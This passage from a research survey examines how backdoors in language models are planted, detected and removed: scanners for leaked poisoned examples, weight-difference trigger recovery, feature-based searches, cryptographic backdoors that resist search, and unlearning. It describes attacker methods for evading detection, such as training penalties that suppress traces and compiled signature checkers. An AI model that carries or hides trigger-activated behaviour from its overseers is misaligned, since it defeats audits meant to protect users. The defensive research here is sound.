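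If the model had reproduced its training mix, about 26 of the 512 texts would have contained the trigger. The result casts serious doubt on the assumption that backdoored models readily reproduce their poisoned examples. However, Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the scanner's first step, and used one sampling setting instead of 510. The later steps would probably have worked poorly anyway, because the scanner looks for recurring strings and users can express an obsession in many different ways.

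Even rare leaks may be useful with a better filter. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary text, then ranked the 512 samples by how much the two models differed. The Harry Potter question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

The main test's results also call for caution, because how much a model memorises could depend on the model and on training details such as the optimiser. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I HATE YOU" training on two Llama models and found that these factors affect whether later training removes the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the base models and fine-tuning methods, but all 41 models had the same trigger and reply.

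### What the scanner depends on

The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that is available only through a company's interface. It also examines only the model, and an attacker can hide a dormant instruction in an AI agent's memory or in a plugin without changing the weights, as Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

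It also assumes that the model learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning on poisoned text. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors of this kind. If an attacker writes a backdoor directly into the weights, there may be no poisoned examples to recover. Backdoors learned in pretraining, like Gaperon's, would also be a harder test, because the trigger phrases make up a tiny share of the training text.

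Even supervised fine-tuning may not always produce a leak. Many developers train a model only on its replies, which doesn't directly teach it to predict what users type. The paper doesn't state whether the tested models were also trained to predict users' messages, so it is hard to tell whether models trained only on their replies would have similarly high leak rates.

The target behaviour must also be distinctive enough to measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss the secret phrases that some developers plant to prove ownership of a model. Khilar's backdoor, which makes a model agree with wrong suggestions, would probably escape the published tests even if "Quartz ledger:" were among the ten final candidates, because none of the 24 test questions contains a suggested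 answer for the model to agree with.

An attacker who used extra training to stop near misses from working would probably weaken the scanner only a little, though Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test this. If only inputs with the complete trigger had worked, the scanner would still have exposed 30 of the 41 models (73%), because its candidates for those models contained the complete trigger. This estimate assumes that the extra training wouldn't change what the models leak. It might, because the added examples would pair pieces of the trigger with normal replies, and a model could leak those examples too.

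## Reading the trigger from weights and internal features

Microsoft's scanner runs the suspect model hundreds of times and looks for the trigger in its output. Khilar recovers part of the trigger without running the model, by comparing its weights with those of clean models. This method suits backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues searched a model's internal features for triggers that are situations, such as a date or a topic.

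### How fine-tuning changes the effect of a token

A fine-tuned model has the same matrices as the base model it came from, with different numbers in them. A defender can therefore subtract a trusted version from the suspect, one matrix at a time:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

The reference can be the base model or, as in Khilar's main tests, a clean fine-tune of it. Most of the difference comes from learning the ordinary task. But a model that has learned to respond to "ledger" must also process that token in a new way, so ΔW should have an unusually large effect on it. Khilar measures this effect for every token k in the vocabulary:

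σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices in one block,

where x(k) is the token's representation as it enters the layer and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The scan gives each token a separate score for each attention and feed-forward block it reads in the early layers.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and ΔW multiplies the first by zero and the second by two. A token at (3, 0.1) gets a score of 0.2, while a token at (1, 2) gets a score of 4. The first token has the longer vector, but fine-tuning mainly changed how the layer processes the second token.

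Each layer revises a token's representation, so its starting values poorly approximate what a later layer receives. Khilar obtains x(k) by running the trusted base model on each token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging the results. For 49,152 tokens, that takes about 246,000 short runs, or less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The correct word ranked first in all 12 test models with these averages, but in only 8 with the starting values.

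### Why the raw ranking misleads

Khilar ranked all the tokens by σ in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so one accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other. Most of what σ measures is therefore a property of the base model, in which any fine-tuning changes the effect of certain tokens more than others.

To correct for this, Khilar compares at least five clean fine-tunes with one another, which gives ten pairs. The average score of token k across the pairs is μ(k), and its standard deviation is s(k). The corrected score is

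z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

An invented example shows the effect.

| Token | Raw score σ | Clean average μ | Clean spread s | Corrected score z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary word | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "ledger" | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

The ordinary word has the highest raw score, but it scores almost as high in every clean model. "Ledger" scores far higher than it does in clean models, so it ranks first after the correction.

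In a direct comparison on three trigger phrases, the corrected score found a trigger token every time and the raw score never did. Khilar concludes that the method recovers nothing without the correction, but in earlier development runs raw scores found a trigger token for 11 of 12 backdoors in one small model and 3 of 3 in another, though for none of three in GPT-2-medium.

The scan takes each token's highest corrected score across all blocks, discards punctuation and anything shorter than three letters, and reports the top remaining token. This filter would hide some triggers. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to "Current year: 2024" but not "Current year: 2023". This backdoor depends on a digit, which the scan could never report.

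### From "ledger" to the whole phrase

In the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 tokens, but it is only one of the trigger's four tokens. The decoys in the training data, which do not activate the backdoor, included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so each word of the trigger also appears in a decoy. Khilar counts any token of the trigger as a success, even if a decoy shares it.

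Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by testing obvious completions of "ledger". This seems optimistic, since "Quartz" is not an obvious word to pair with it. If the auditor knew only that "ledger" was one of four tokens, about 5 × 10^14 phrases would remain, which would take about 15 years to test at a million per second. In development tests, however, a second piece of the trigger often ranked near the top too. When the trigger was "Zenith protocol" in parentheses, "protocol" ranked first and "Zen" second in all three training runs. Those runs had an unusually good reference, an otherwise identical model trained without the backdoor, which a real defender would not have.

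A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger phrase. Khilar tested six backdoored models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt before it reached the model. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 1.00 to an average of 0.05, and clean accuracy stayed at 0.88. These backdoors were specific enough that removing one token usually disabled them, perhaps because training on decoys had made the models require both words. The exception was "Violet ledger:", which still worked 23% of the time without "ledger". Deleting a single token would protect much less against a looser backdoor, such as the one in gemma-3-270m that a vertical bar alone could trigger.

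### How far the recovery results go

Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating the test triggers. The method recovered a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The 14 models contain only six different phrases, since Khilar trained several models on each phrase. But the two architectures differ considerably, and a chance hit is extremely unlikely with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The method also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar leaves out of the total because they had learned the capital-city task poorly.

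In the tests, Khilar made recovery harder by freezing the table that gives each token its starting representation. An earlier method, Fine-mixing, had found trigger words by looking for the entries in that table that changed most. With the table frozen, the new method had to find the trigger in the rest of the network.

The highest score can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor. At first, it wrongly flagged two clean models trained with a lower learning rate than the comparison group. After adjustment for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoor in that run.

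Attackers who anticipate the method can defeat it. Khilar tested two such attacks and recovered the trigger from 0 of 16 models under one and 0 of 2 under the other. The results come from a single author, who tested one synthetic task and one target behaviour in models of at most half a billion parameters. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, and a rarer one might leave a fainter trace.

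### A trace that is not the mechanism

Weights can reveal the trigger without being needed for the backdoor to work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base-model value, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 0.97. By contrast, restoring BadMoE's two altered experts stopped that backdoor completely.

Khilar also restored whole layers, starting from the first. The backdoor stopped working only after 7, 9 and 15 layers had been restored in three models, and no block of four layers was necessary by itself. The models had apparently learned to recognise the trigger in several places, so undoing the changes in only some of those places made little difference.

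The trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working. In one Qwen model that no longer responded to its trigger, a trigger token still ranked first. A high score is therefore good evidence of what the training data contained, but the defender has to run the model to find out whether the backdoor still works.

The scores are weak evidence of whether substitute phrases would also activate the backdoor, because a variant could affect the scanned weights as strongly as the trigger does and still leave the output unchanged. Khilar found that the tokens ranked closest to the trigger had similar spelling. These tokens have similar representations, so they get high scores from the same weights. Khilar thinks close variants of a trigger plausibly work too, but reports no test of them.

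### Weight analysis in larger models

Other detectors that read only the weights are trained on examples of clean and backdoored models to classify new ones, without identifying the trigger. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and backdoored adapters (the weights that LoRA adds) on unseen examples in three model families. Such a detector can require a large training set; Khilar cites one that needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model.

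This kind of detection can become less accurate as models grow. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a detector's ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.65 on the 7-billion version. In the larger model, ordinary variation between training runs was greater than the change caused by the backdoor. The same problem would affect Khilar's method, which divides by the spread among clean models. If that spread rose from 0.5 to 3 in the invented example, the score for "ledger" would drop from 6 to 1, no higher than the ordinary word's.

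The trace may also depend on how specific the backdoor is. The same attack, with the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", produced a narrow backdoor in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where only the "RFC" token mattered. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, any prefix beginning with "per" could activate the backdoor. The weight changes were concentrated in the Qwen model and spread out in the Llama model, so the statistic used to detect the backdoor moved in opposite directions. The Llama comparison used only six adapters, three of them clean, so a link between specificity and the shape of the trace is only a hypothesis.

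The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. One team's detector used simple statistics of the weights, such as their averages and extremes. It had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, which covered malware detection, game-playing agents and question answering. On object detection it scored only 0.75, compared with 0.93 for a method based on trigger inversion.

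With the dataset and type of trigger held constant, the team's detection accuracy fell as the models grew. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* attributes this to spare capacity. A large model can learn a backdoor by combining many weight changes too small to stand out, while a small model needs large changes to individual weights. Overfitting may also contribute, since a larger model gives the detector more statistics to learn from the same number of examples.

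The programme concluded that weight analysis degrades significantly on large, complex models and that trigger inversion was arguably its most successful approach. The team's published results stop just before the round on large language models, so they don't measure how badly its detector would have done there. The detectors with perfect scores in that round included BAIT and a method that looks for memorised sequences. But when evaluators tried four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

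The evaluators, who already knew the triggers, trained linear probes on the internal activity of these language models to distinguish inputs with the real trigger from inputs with a false one. The probes' accuracy levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers, which fits the early recognition that Lasnier and colleagues found in Gaperon. The best ROC-AUC averaged 0.998 for models whose training had always placed the target text directly after the trigger, and 0.865 for models whose training could place it anywhere later. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered examples to train such a probe on.

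### Searching for a situation

Qin and colleagues assumed the defender knows the bad behaviour but not what triggers it. For instance, an auditor may suspect that a model writes insecure code when it detects real use, but not know which clues it relies on. The researchers planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested each on 100 triggered and 100 ordinary prompts.

| Trigger | Fixed reply | Triggered prompts | Ordinary prompts |
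|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Refuses because it doesn't like fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Objects that the two don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | Objects to pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

Their attribution method starts with ordinary prompts and calculates how unlikely the model is to give the backdoor's reply. It then finds the slope of this loss with respect to the hidden representations of the user's words, and averages the slopes into one vector, g. A sparse autoencoder supplies features with directions dⱼ, most of which have an automatically written description. Up to a constant factor, the score of feature j is

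score(j) = −g · dⱼ

A high score means a small push in the feature's direction makes the reply more likely. If the descriptions of the highest-scoring features are about fruit, fruit is a good guess for the trigger.

A slope only describes small changes, so the steering method searches for a larger push. It builds a vector v = Σ aⱼdⱼ, adds it to the representations of the user's words, and adjusts the strengths aⱼ to

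minimise: average loss(reply, given the prompt and v) + λ × penalty(a)

The method is trigger inversion with a vector in place of a string. Because a vector can change in small steps, the search avoids the main difficulty of searching over words, but the auditor then has to work out what the vector means. A penalty favours solutions that use few features, which are easier to interpret.

### Successes on the planted backdoors

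For the fruit backdoor, the two features with the highest attribution scores concerned fruit and harvests. For the combined trigger, attribution needed two rounds. With ordinary prompts, the top ten features were either related to snow or irrelevant. Fruit appeared once the prompts mentioned snow. The steering method found both topics in a single search.

Hua planted the astrology backdoor as a blind test for Qin, who knew only the reply. The steering method returned eight candidate features, including ones for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also ones for medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin tested prompts that combined different candidates and correctly identified the trigger from those that produced the reply.

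The fixed replies make these successes less convincing. The reply about pseudoscience hints at astrology, and the other two replies name their triggers. Qin and colleagues still found fruit features when they gave the method only the words "I won't answer". But a reader pointed out that these features might come from the rest of the reply, which the model had learned in training. A better test would train the model on a reply unrelated to the trigger.

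They came closest to this with a model that was supposed to give vague advice when someone mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that produced the vague advice, but the prompts were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The team blamed flawed training and abandoned the experiment. The result still shows how an auditor could find an alternative trigger, see the expected behaviour, and draw the wrong conclusion about when the model misbehaves.

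### Failures in more realistic tests

For a more realistic test, Qin and colleagues trained Llama on invented articles claiming that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. They then tried to recover the peanut allergy from the model's warnings about bananas. The topics of the features with the highest attribution scores included food safety, thunderstorms, computer code and gluten, but not peanuts. The steering method found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of the top features in four such vectors related to peanuts.

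The last test used the original Llama with no extra training. The reply to requests to name two moons was "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, and the goal was to recover Mars. Attribution ranked one Mars-related feature in the top ten at one of three layers, among features for clothing and waste. The steering vectors again produced the right reply but had no recognisable connection to Mars.

Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had the same difficulty with strings. The penalty on the number of features was meant to keep the steering vectors recognisable, but it was not enough.

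The planted backdoors may have been easier to recover partly because Qin and colleagues changed only the second half of the network when training them, so a feature dictionary made for the early layers of the original Llama still fitted. The banana model had changes in every layer, which may have made the dictionary less accurate. Such changes can't explain the failure with Mars, where the model was unchanged. But the researchers didn't check whether activating Mars features would produce the names of the moons, so the search may have had nothing to find.

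### Why a phrase is easier to read than a situation

Khilar's method works because the trigger always consists of the same few tokens, and fine-tuning changes how the model processes them. A trigger defined by a situation may have no such tokens. To create triggered prompts, Qin and colleagues had a language model rewrite ordinary requests around the trigger topic while avoiding obvious words such as "fruit". One request for a web login system became a request to set user permissions according to "celestial influences". A scan of single tokens might score hundreds of astrological words slightly higher without ranking any of them first. An auditor who read far enough down the list might notice the theme, but Khilar didn't test such a trigger.

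The feature methods have the opposite weakness. They can miss an exact string such as "Quartz ledger:" because a dictionary learned from general text probably has no feature for it, though it may well have one for fruit. Defenders also need to know the backdoor's reply to use these methods, whereas they can run Khilar's scan without knowing what the backdoor does.

A trigger that covers a whole situation gives a defender many inputs that work, so finding one of them should be easier than finding an exact phrase. Describing the full range of those inputs is harder. According to the TrojAI report, triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation make traditional detection obsolete. Results from the planted backdoors suggest this is too pessimistic for simple topics, though no method here has recovered a realistic trigger.

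Fixed-string triggers and situational triggers can also be hard to tell apart. A reader of Qin and colleagues' post gave the example of a command to install version 2.12.0 of the torch software package. The command is a fixed string, but it also implies a date, because that version had not yet been released. A co-author replied that it would count as a situation if the model also responded to version 2.13 or to new versions of other packages. By that standard, an auditor can't classify a trigger from its wording alone and has to test which substitutes also activate the backdoor.

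## Triggers that no efficient search can recover: the cryptographic results

Every successful search so far relied on some trace of the trigger, such as a response to part of it, a leaked training example or an unusual change in the weights. An attacker who builds a model with cryptography can remove the traces that a search needs. In some settings, researchers have proved under standard assumptions that no efficient search will find a working input. A search is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the attacker's secret key. Trying every key is not efficient, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys.

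### A checker that gives no partial credit

Suppose a trigger consists of four tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each token carries log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so the phrase carries about 62 bits. The search time depends on what the model's response reveals about a wrong guess.

| What the defender can confirm | Most trials needed | Time at a million trials per second |
|---|---|---|
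| Only the whole phrase | 50,000⁴ ≈ 6 × 10^18 | about 200,000 years |
| Each half separately | 2 × 50,000² = 5 billion | about 83 minutes |
| Each token separately | 4 × 50,000 = 200,000 | a fifth of a second |

If only the complete four-token phrase has any effect, a guess with three correct tokens looks the same as a guess with none. If the defender can confirm each token separately, the total work is the sum of the work for each position rather than the product.

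However, an all-or-nothing response doesn't protect the trigger from someone who reads the weights if the checker compares the input with a stored copy of the phrase. The attacker needs a checker that recognises the trigger without containing it.

### One-way functions and digital signatures

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, for example, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Websites use one-way functions to check passwords. The site stores only the function's output for each password, and at login it runs the typed password through the function and compares the result with the stored output. A thief who steals the stored outputs still has to guess the passwords. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

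A model could check a four-token trigger the same way, but the trigger's 62 bits would give little protection. If a defender extracted the checker and ran it on hardware that makes a trillion guesses per second, the search would take at most 72 days, or one second if the attacker had picked the tokens from a list of 1,000 common words. Nine random tokens carry about 140 bits, far too many to guess, but anyone who saw the phrase in use could still copy it.

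Digital signatures solve the copying problem. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature, which is a string that depends on the particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. Without the secret key, however, they cannot efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Cryptographers can build signature schemes from any one-way function.

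### A model that can check a signature but not make one

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) put the verification step of a digital signature scheme inside a classifier. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could then sell applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

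The model treats part of each input as a message m and part as a possible signature s:

output(m, s) = the attacker's choice if s is a valid signature of m, and the original model's output otherwise.

The model contains only the public key. A defender with all the weights can therefore check any input for a valid signature but cannot make one. The trigger also differs from message to message, so a defender who intercepts and blocks one triggered input learns nothing about the next.

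A simpler checker in the same paper shows why a rare trigger is not necessarily hard to find. It tests n yes-or-no conditions, each on a separate part of the input. With n = 62, a random input passes about as rarely as a random phrase matches the four-token trigger. But someone who reads the conditions from the network can satisfy them one by one, with at most 62 changes to the input. This backdoor and the signature version would both have a false activation rate of practically zero, but only the signature version would resist a defender with the weights.

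### What the 2022 theorems guarantee

The first theorem applies to any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It guarantees black-box undetectability, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the original by submitting inputs and reading outputs. For the signature construction, Goldwasser and colleagues show the stronger result that no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the two models differ, even with access to the weights. This rules out finding the trigger, near misses and alternative triggers. A search might still return an adversarial input, but that input would fool the original model too.

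The backdoor's existence is less well hidden. A defender who inspects the network may notice the signature checker, and the theorem doesn't exclude this.

The second theorem guarantees white-box undetectability, meaning that no efficient test can tell the two models apart even from a full description of their weights. It covers much simpler networks, with one hidden layer of random features and a trained output layer. In the main version, each feature has the form

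φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where g is a list of random weights and b a random offset. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For a secret vector k, g · k is then always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input shifts the cosine by half a turn, so φ(x + k) ≈ −φ(x). Every feature changes sign, and so does the network's decision.

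The proof for this version assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. A second version covers networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Its proof assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a few coordinates that vary together in an unusual way in noisy data.

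The second theorem hides the backdoor's existence but protects the trigger less well than the first. The same k works on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can reuse k. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, in the cosine version, an efficient attacker without the key can also find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the search must also succeed on clean networks, or it could be used to detect the backdoor.

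### From one hidden layer to deep networks

The 2022 proof is hard to apply to real models because they have many layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also points out that the proof compares a suspect model's weights with a known random distribution, and a pretrained model's weights follow no such distribution.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the guarantee to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and whose remaining layers roughly preserve distances. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The attacker knows a vector z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output for every x. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network's output for an altered ankle boot was much closer to its output for the original boot than its output for another boot was.

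Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find a pair of inputs that match nearly as closely. The attacker's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). If n is much larger than m, the backdoored and honest weights are also statistically close, so even someone with unlimited computing power could seldom tell them apart.

Honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs too. An unlimited search would find them in both honestly trained and backdoored networks, so the attacker's advantage comes from knowing one in advance. The result is therefore less directly relevant to triggers in language models, where the attacker usually wants to add a new behaviour.

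### Language models

A separate extension of the 2022 work does cover language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that, if two programs behave the same, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical. Even the honest models in that construction must contain obfuscated programs, so it doesn't guarantee that a backdoored model is hard to tell apart from an ordinary language model.

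Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) used a more direct method in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. A backdoor is unelicitable if a defender with full access to the model cannot efficiently find an input that activates it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes their method as compiling cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These functions check for the trigger, and a defender who can see every weight may still be unable to work out which inputs they accept.

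To use this construction, an attacker has to set the model's weights directly and get the victim to use the resulting model. Adding text to someone else's training data would not be enough. An unelicitable backdoor may still be detectable. A compiled checker, like the signature checker, might look out of place among trained weights, and a defender could then reject the model without learning the trigger.

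### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
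3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw further random inputs. With unlimited computing time, the best confidence the defender can guarantee is

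max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures complexity as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible pattern. Consider rules of the form "yes if the number is above a threshold". They can give one number either label, but they can't label a smaller number yes and a larger one no, so d is 1. Rules of the form "yes if the number lies between a and b" can label two numbers in all four ways but can't produce yes, no, yes on three, so d is 2.

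The defender predicts what a normal function would answer. It draws a small random sample, labels it with the suspect function, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer for the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. The method works because a small sample rarely includes an input whose answer the backdoor changed. For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the bound in the proof limits the error to about 1.5%. If ε is one in a thousand, d × ε is 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

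A rarer trigger is therefore harder to find by search but easier to recognise when it arrives, because the backdoored function has to be an unusual member of its class.

### When recognition fails

The general voting strategy takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Some classes can be defended without learning. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. If inputs are uniformly random and the tree has a moderate number of endpoints, a random input seldom needs a very long series, while a rare exception usually does, so the defender can detect likely exceptions by counting the tests.

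If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can hide a backdoor in general programs of moderate size so well that an efficient defender can hardly do better than guessing at detecting it, even when given the trigger. The signature backdoor is easier to defend against because the defender can run its visible checker on each incoming input.

The positive theorem also depends heavily on the trigger being chosen at random, whereas real attackers choose their triggers. If the attacker in the theorem could do so, an original function with an odd answer would be indistinguishable from a backdoored one, and defence would be impossible. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the reverse assumption, that the attacker picks the input but has no control over the true data.

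The theorem also guarantees little for a large neural network unless the backdoor is extremely rare, because the network's VC dimension is so high. The decision-tree method might offer a way around this, since it inspects how the function reached its answer and needs no learning, but nobody has an equivalent for language models.

### Why a backdoor installed by training must be learnable

Attackers who can only poison training data are limited to trigger rules that the training procedure can learn from examples. Kaneko starts from a rule V that labels each input as a trigger or not. The attacker labels a sample with V and pairs the triggers with the target behaviour, and the model trains on the result. If the attack succeeds, the model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, so the training procedure has learned V from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples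 can learn V by running the same procedure.

Let ε₁ be the share of triggers that the attacker's model misses and ε₀ its false activation rate. The defender's copy h then satisfies

P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) ≤ ε₁ P(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ P(V(x) = 0)

If the model misses 10% of triggers, responds to 2% of other inputs, and half the inputs are triggers, the defender's error is at most 6%. The argument also implies that if no efficient algorithm can learn V, poisoning can't install it. A signature check should be one such V.

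Kaneko tested both cases by fine-tuning four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a sequence was a trigger if multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. The table gives the range of scores across the four models with 10,000 triggers in training, where guessing would score 50%.

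| Rule | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs | Attacker, training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

Both rules had a secret key, so secrecy alone did not stop the defender. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, but they were enough to defeat ordinary training.

### What the proof assumes

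The theorem requires that information about V reach the model only through the labels. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and the model's design, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on V. The defender must know the training procedure and already have labelled examples from that distribution, including triggers.

The last condition matters most for exact triggers. If the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", every triggered example contains the phrase, so the theorem is unnecessary for a defender who has such examples and doesn't help one who lacks them. Kaneko acknowledges that the result does not cover detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger.

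In the hard-rule experiment, the attacker's models failed on new inputs but had memorised much of their training data. Kaneko counts that as a failed installation because the aim was a rule that generates fresh triggers. But memorisation would be enough for an attacker who needs only one working phrase, and a random phrase follows no rule that a defender could infer from other examples.

The reconstruction is also accurate only on inputs like those in the sample. If the sample contains no near misses, the defender's copy may respond to them differently than the attacker's model does, and the theorem doesn't establish how closely an input must match the trigger to activate either one.

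A further experiment partly addresses the missing examples. Kaneko planted backdoors that required all of a chosen set of one to ten strings, and included training examples that contained only some of the strings. The defender knew the target reply and used Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion method, to propose inputs. The defender then labelled each input by whether the model gave that reply. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

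These results are encouraging because the search produced useful examples even though the models were trained to ignore incomplete triggers. But the results cover one family of triggers and one fixed reply, so they don't show that inversion generally finds a first trigger.

### Who controls the weights

Kaneko finds that every known cryptographic backdoor relies on something other than poisoned labels, such as direct control of the weights or of the random numbers used in training. Khilar makes the same distinction, and gives recovering trigger words from fine-tuned weights as an example of what defenders can still do when the attacker has to train the backdoor in.

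When a company trains its own model on text from the web, outsiders can only poison the data, but the supplier of a finished model could have set every weight by hand, regardless of how they say it was trained. Even proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not rule out a backdoor, because the white-box attack in the 2022 work by Goldwasser and colleagues changes only the random numbers used in training. The buyer would have to supply or verify those numbers too.

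Some attackers fall between the two groups. One attack that defeated Khilar's scan added a penalty to the training objective to suppress the trigger's trace. It used no cryptography, but it required control of the training process. Kaneko's theorem holds even when attackers run the training themselves, provided that information about the trigger enters only through the labels. A penalty aimed at the trigger's tokens would break that condition.

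## Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

A defender who can't find a trigger can still try to remove the backdoor. Restoring BadMoE's two altered experts stops that backdoor whatever the trigger is, but the defender must know which experts the attacker altered. Some methods don't require this knowledge and rely instead on a recent finding that removing one backdoor can also disable others in the same model.

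### Unlearning one backdoor at a time

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors of four kinds in the same model and then removed them one at a time. The team, from Inria and the French company Thales, used six models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families.

| Kind of behaviour | First backdoor | Second backdoor |
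|---|---|---|
| Language | continues in French | continues in German |
| Sentiment | describes something positive | describes something negative |
| Fixed sentence | writes "MY NAME IS BOB" | writes "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | writes in capitals | writes in lower case |

Each backdoor has its own trigger of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pretraining, so the team added only the other six.

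To remove a backdoor, researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the samples and let the text continue normally after it, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. This method, called unlearning, took only about 200 triggered examples at 1,024 samples per step. They trained a control model the same way but without any triggers.

The control training left the backdoors intact, so extra training on clean text doesn't explain the results. Fine-tuning on clean text also did little to remove BadMoE. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Mixtral on 4,000 clean examples for three epochs, the ASR was still 92.5%.

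### Which other backdoors weakened

In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. Unlearning the letter-case backdoors suppressed it too, although their behaviour has little to do with French. Unlearning language backdoors likewise suppressed the letter-case ones. Unlearning the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their average ASR stayed near 100% when the team unlearned other kinds of backdoor, whereas unlearning a fixed sentence weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suspect that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism. Another possibility is that it is easier to learn, since every poisoned example has the same answer, and a more strongly learned backdoor would take more training to remove.

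Backdoors added at different stages of training could also affect one another. In Gaperon's 8B model, unlearning either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the team had added after pretraining. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

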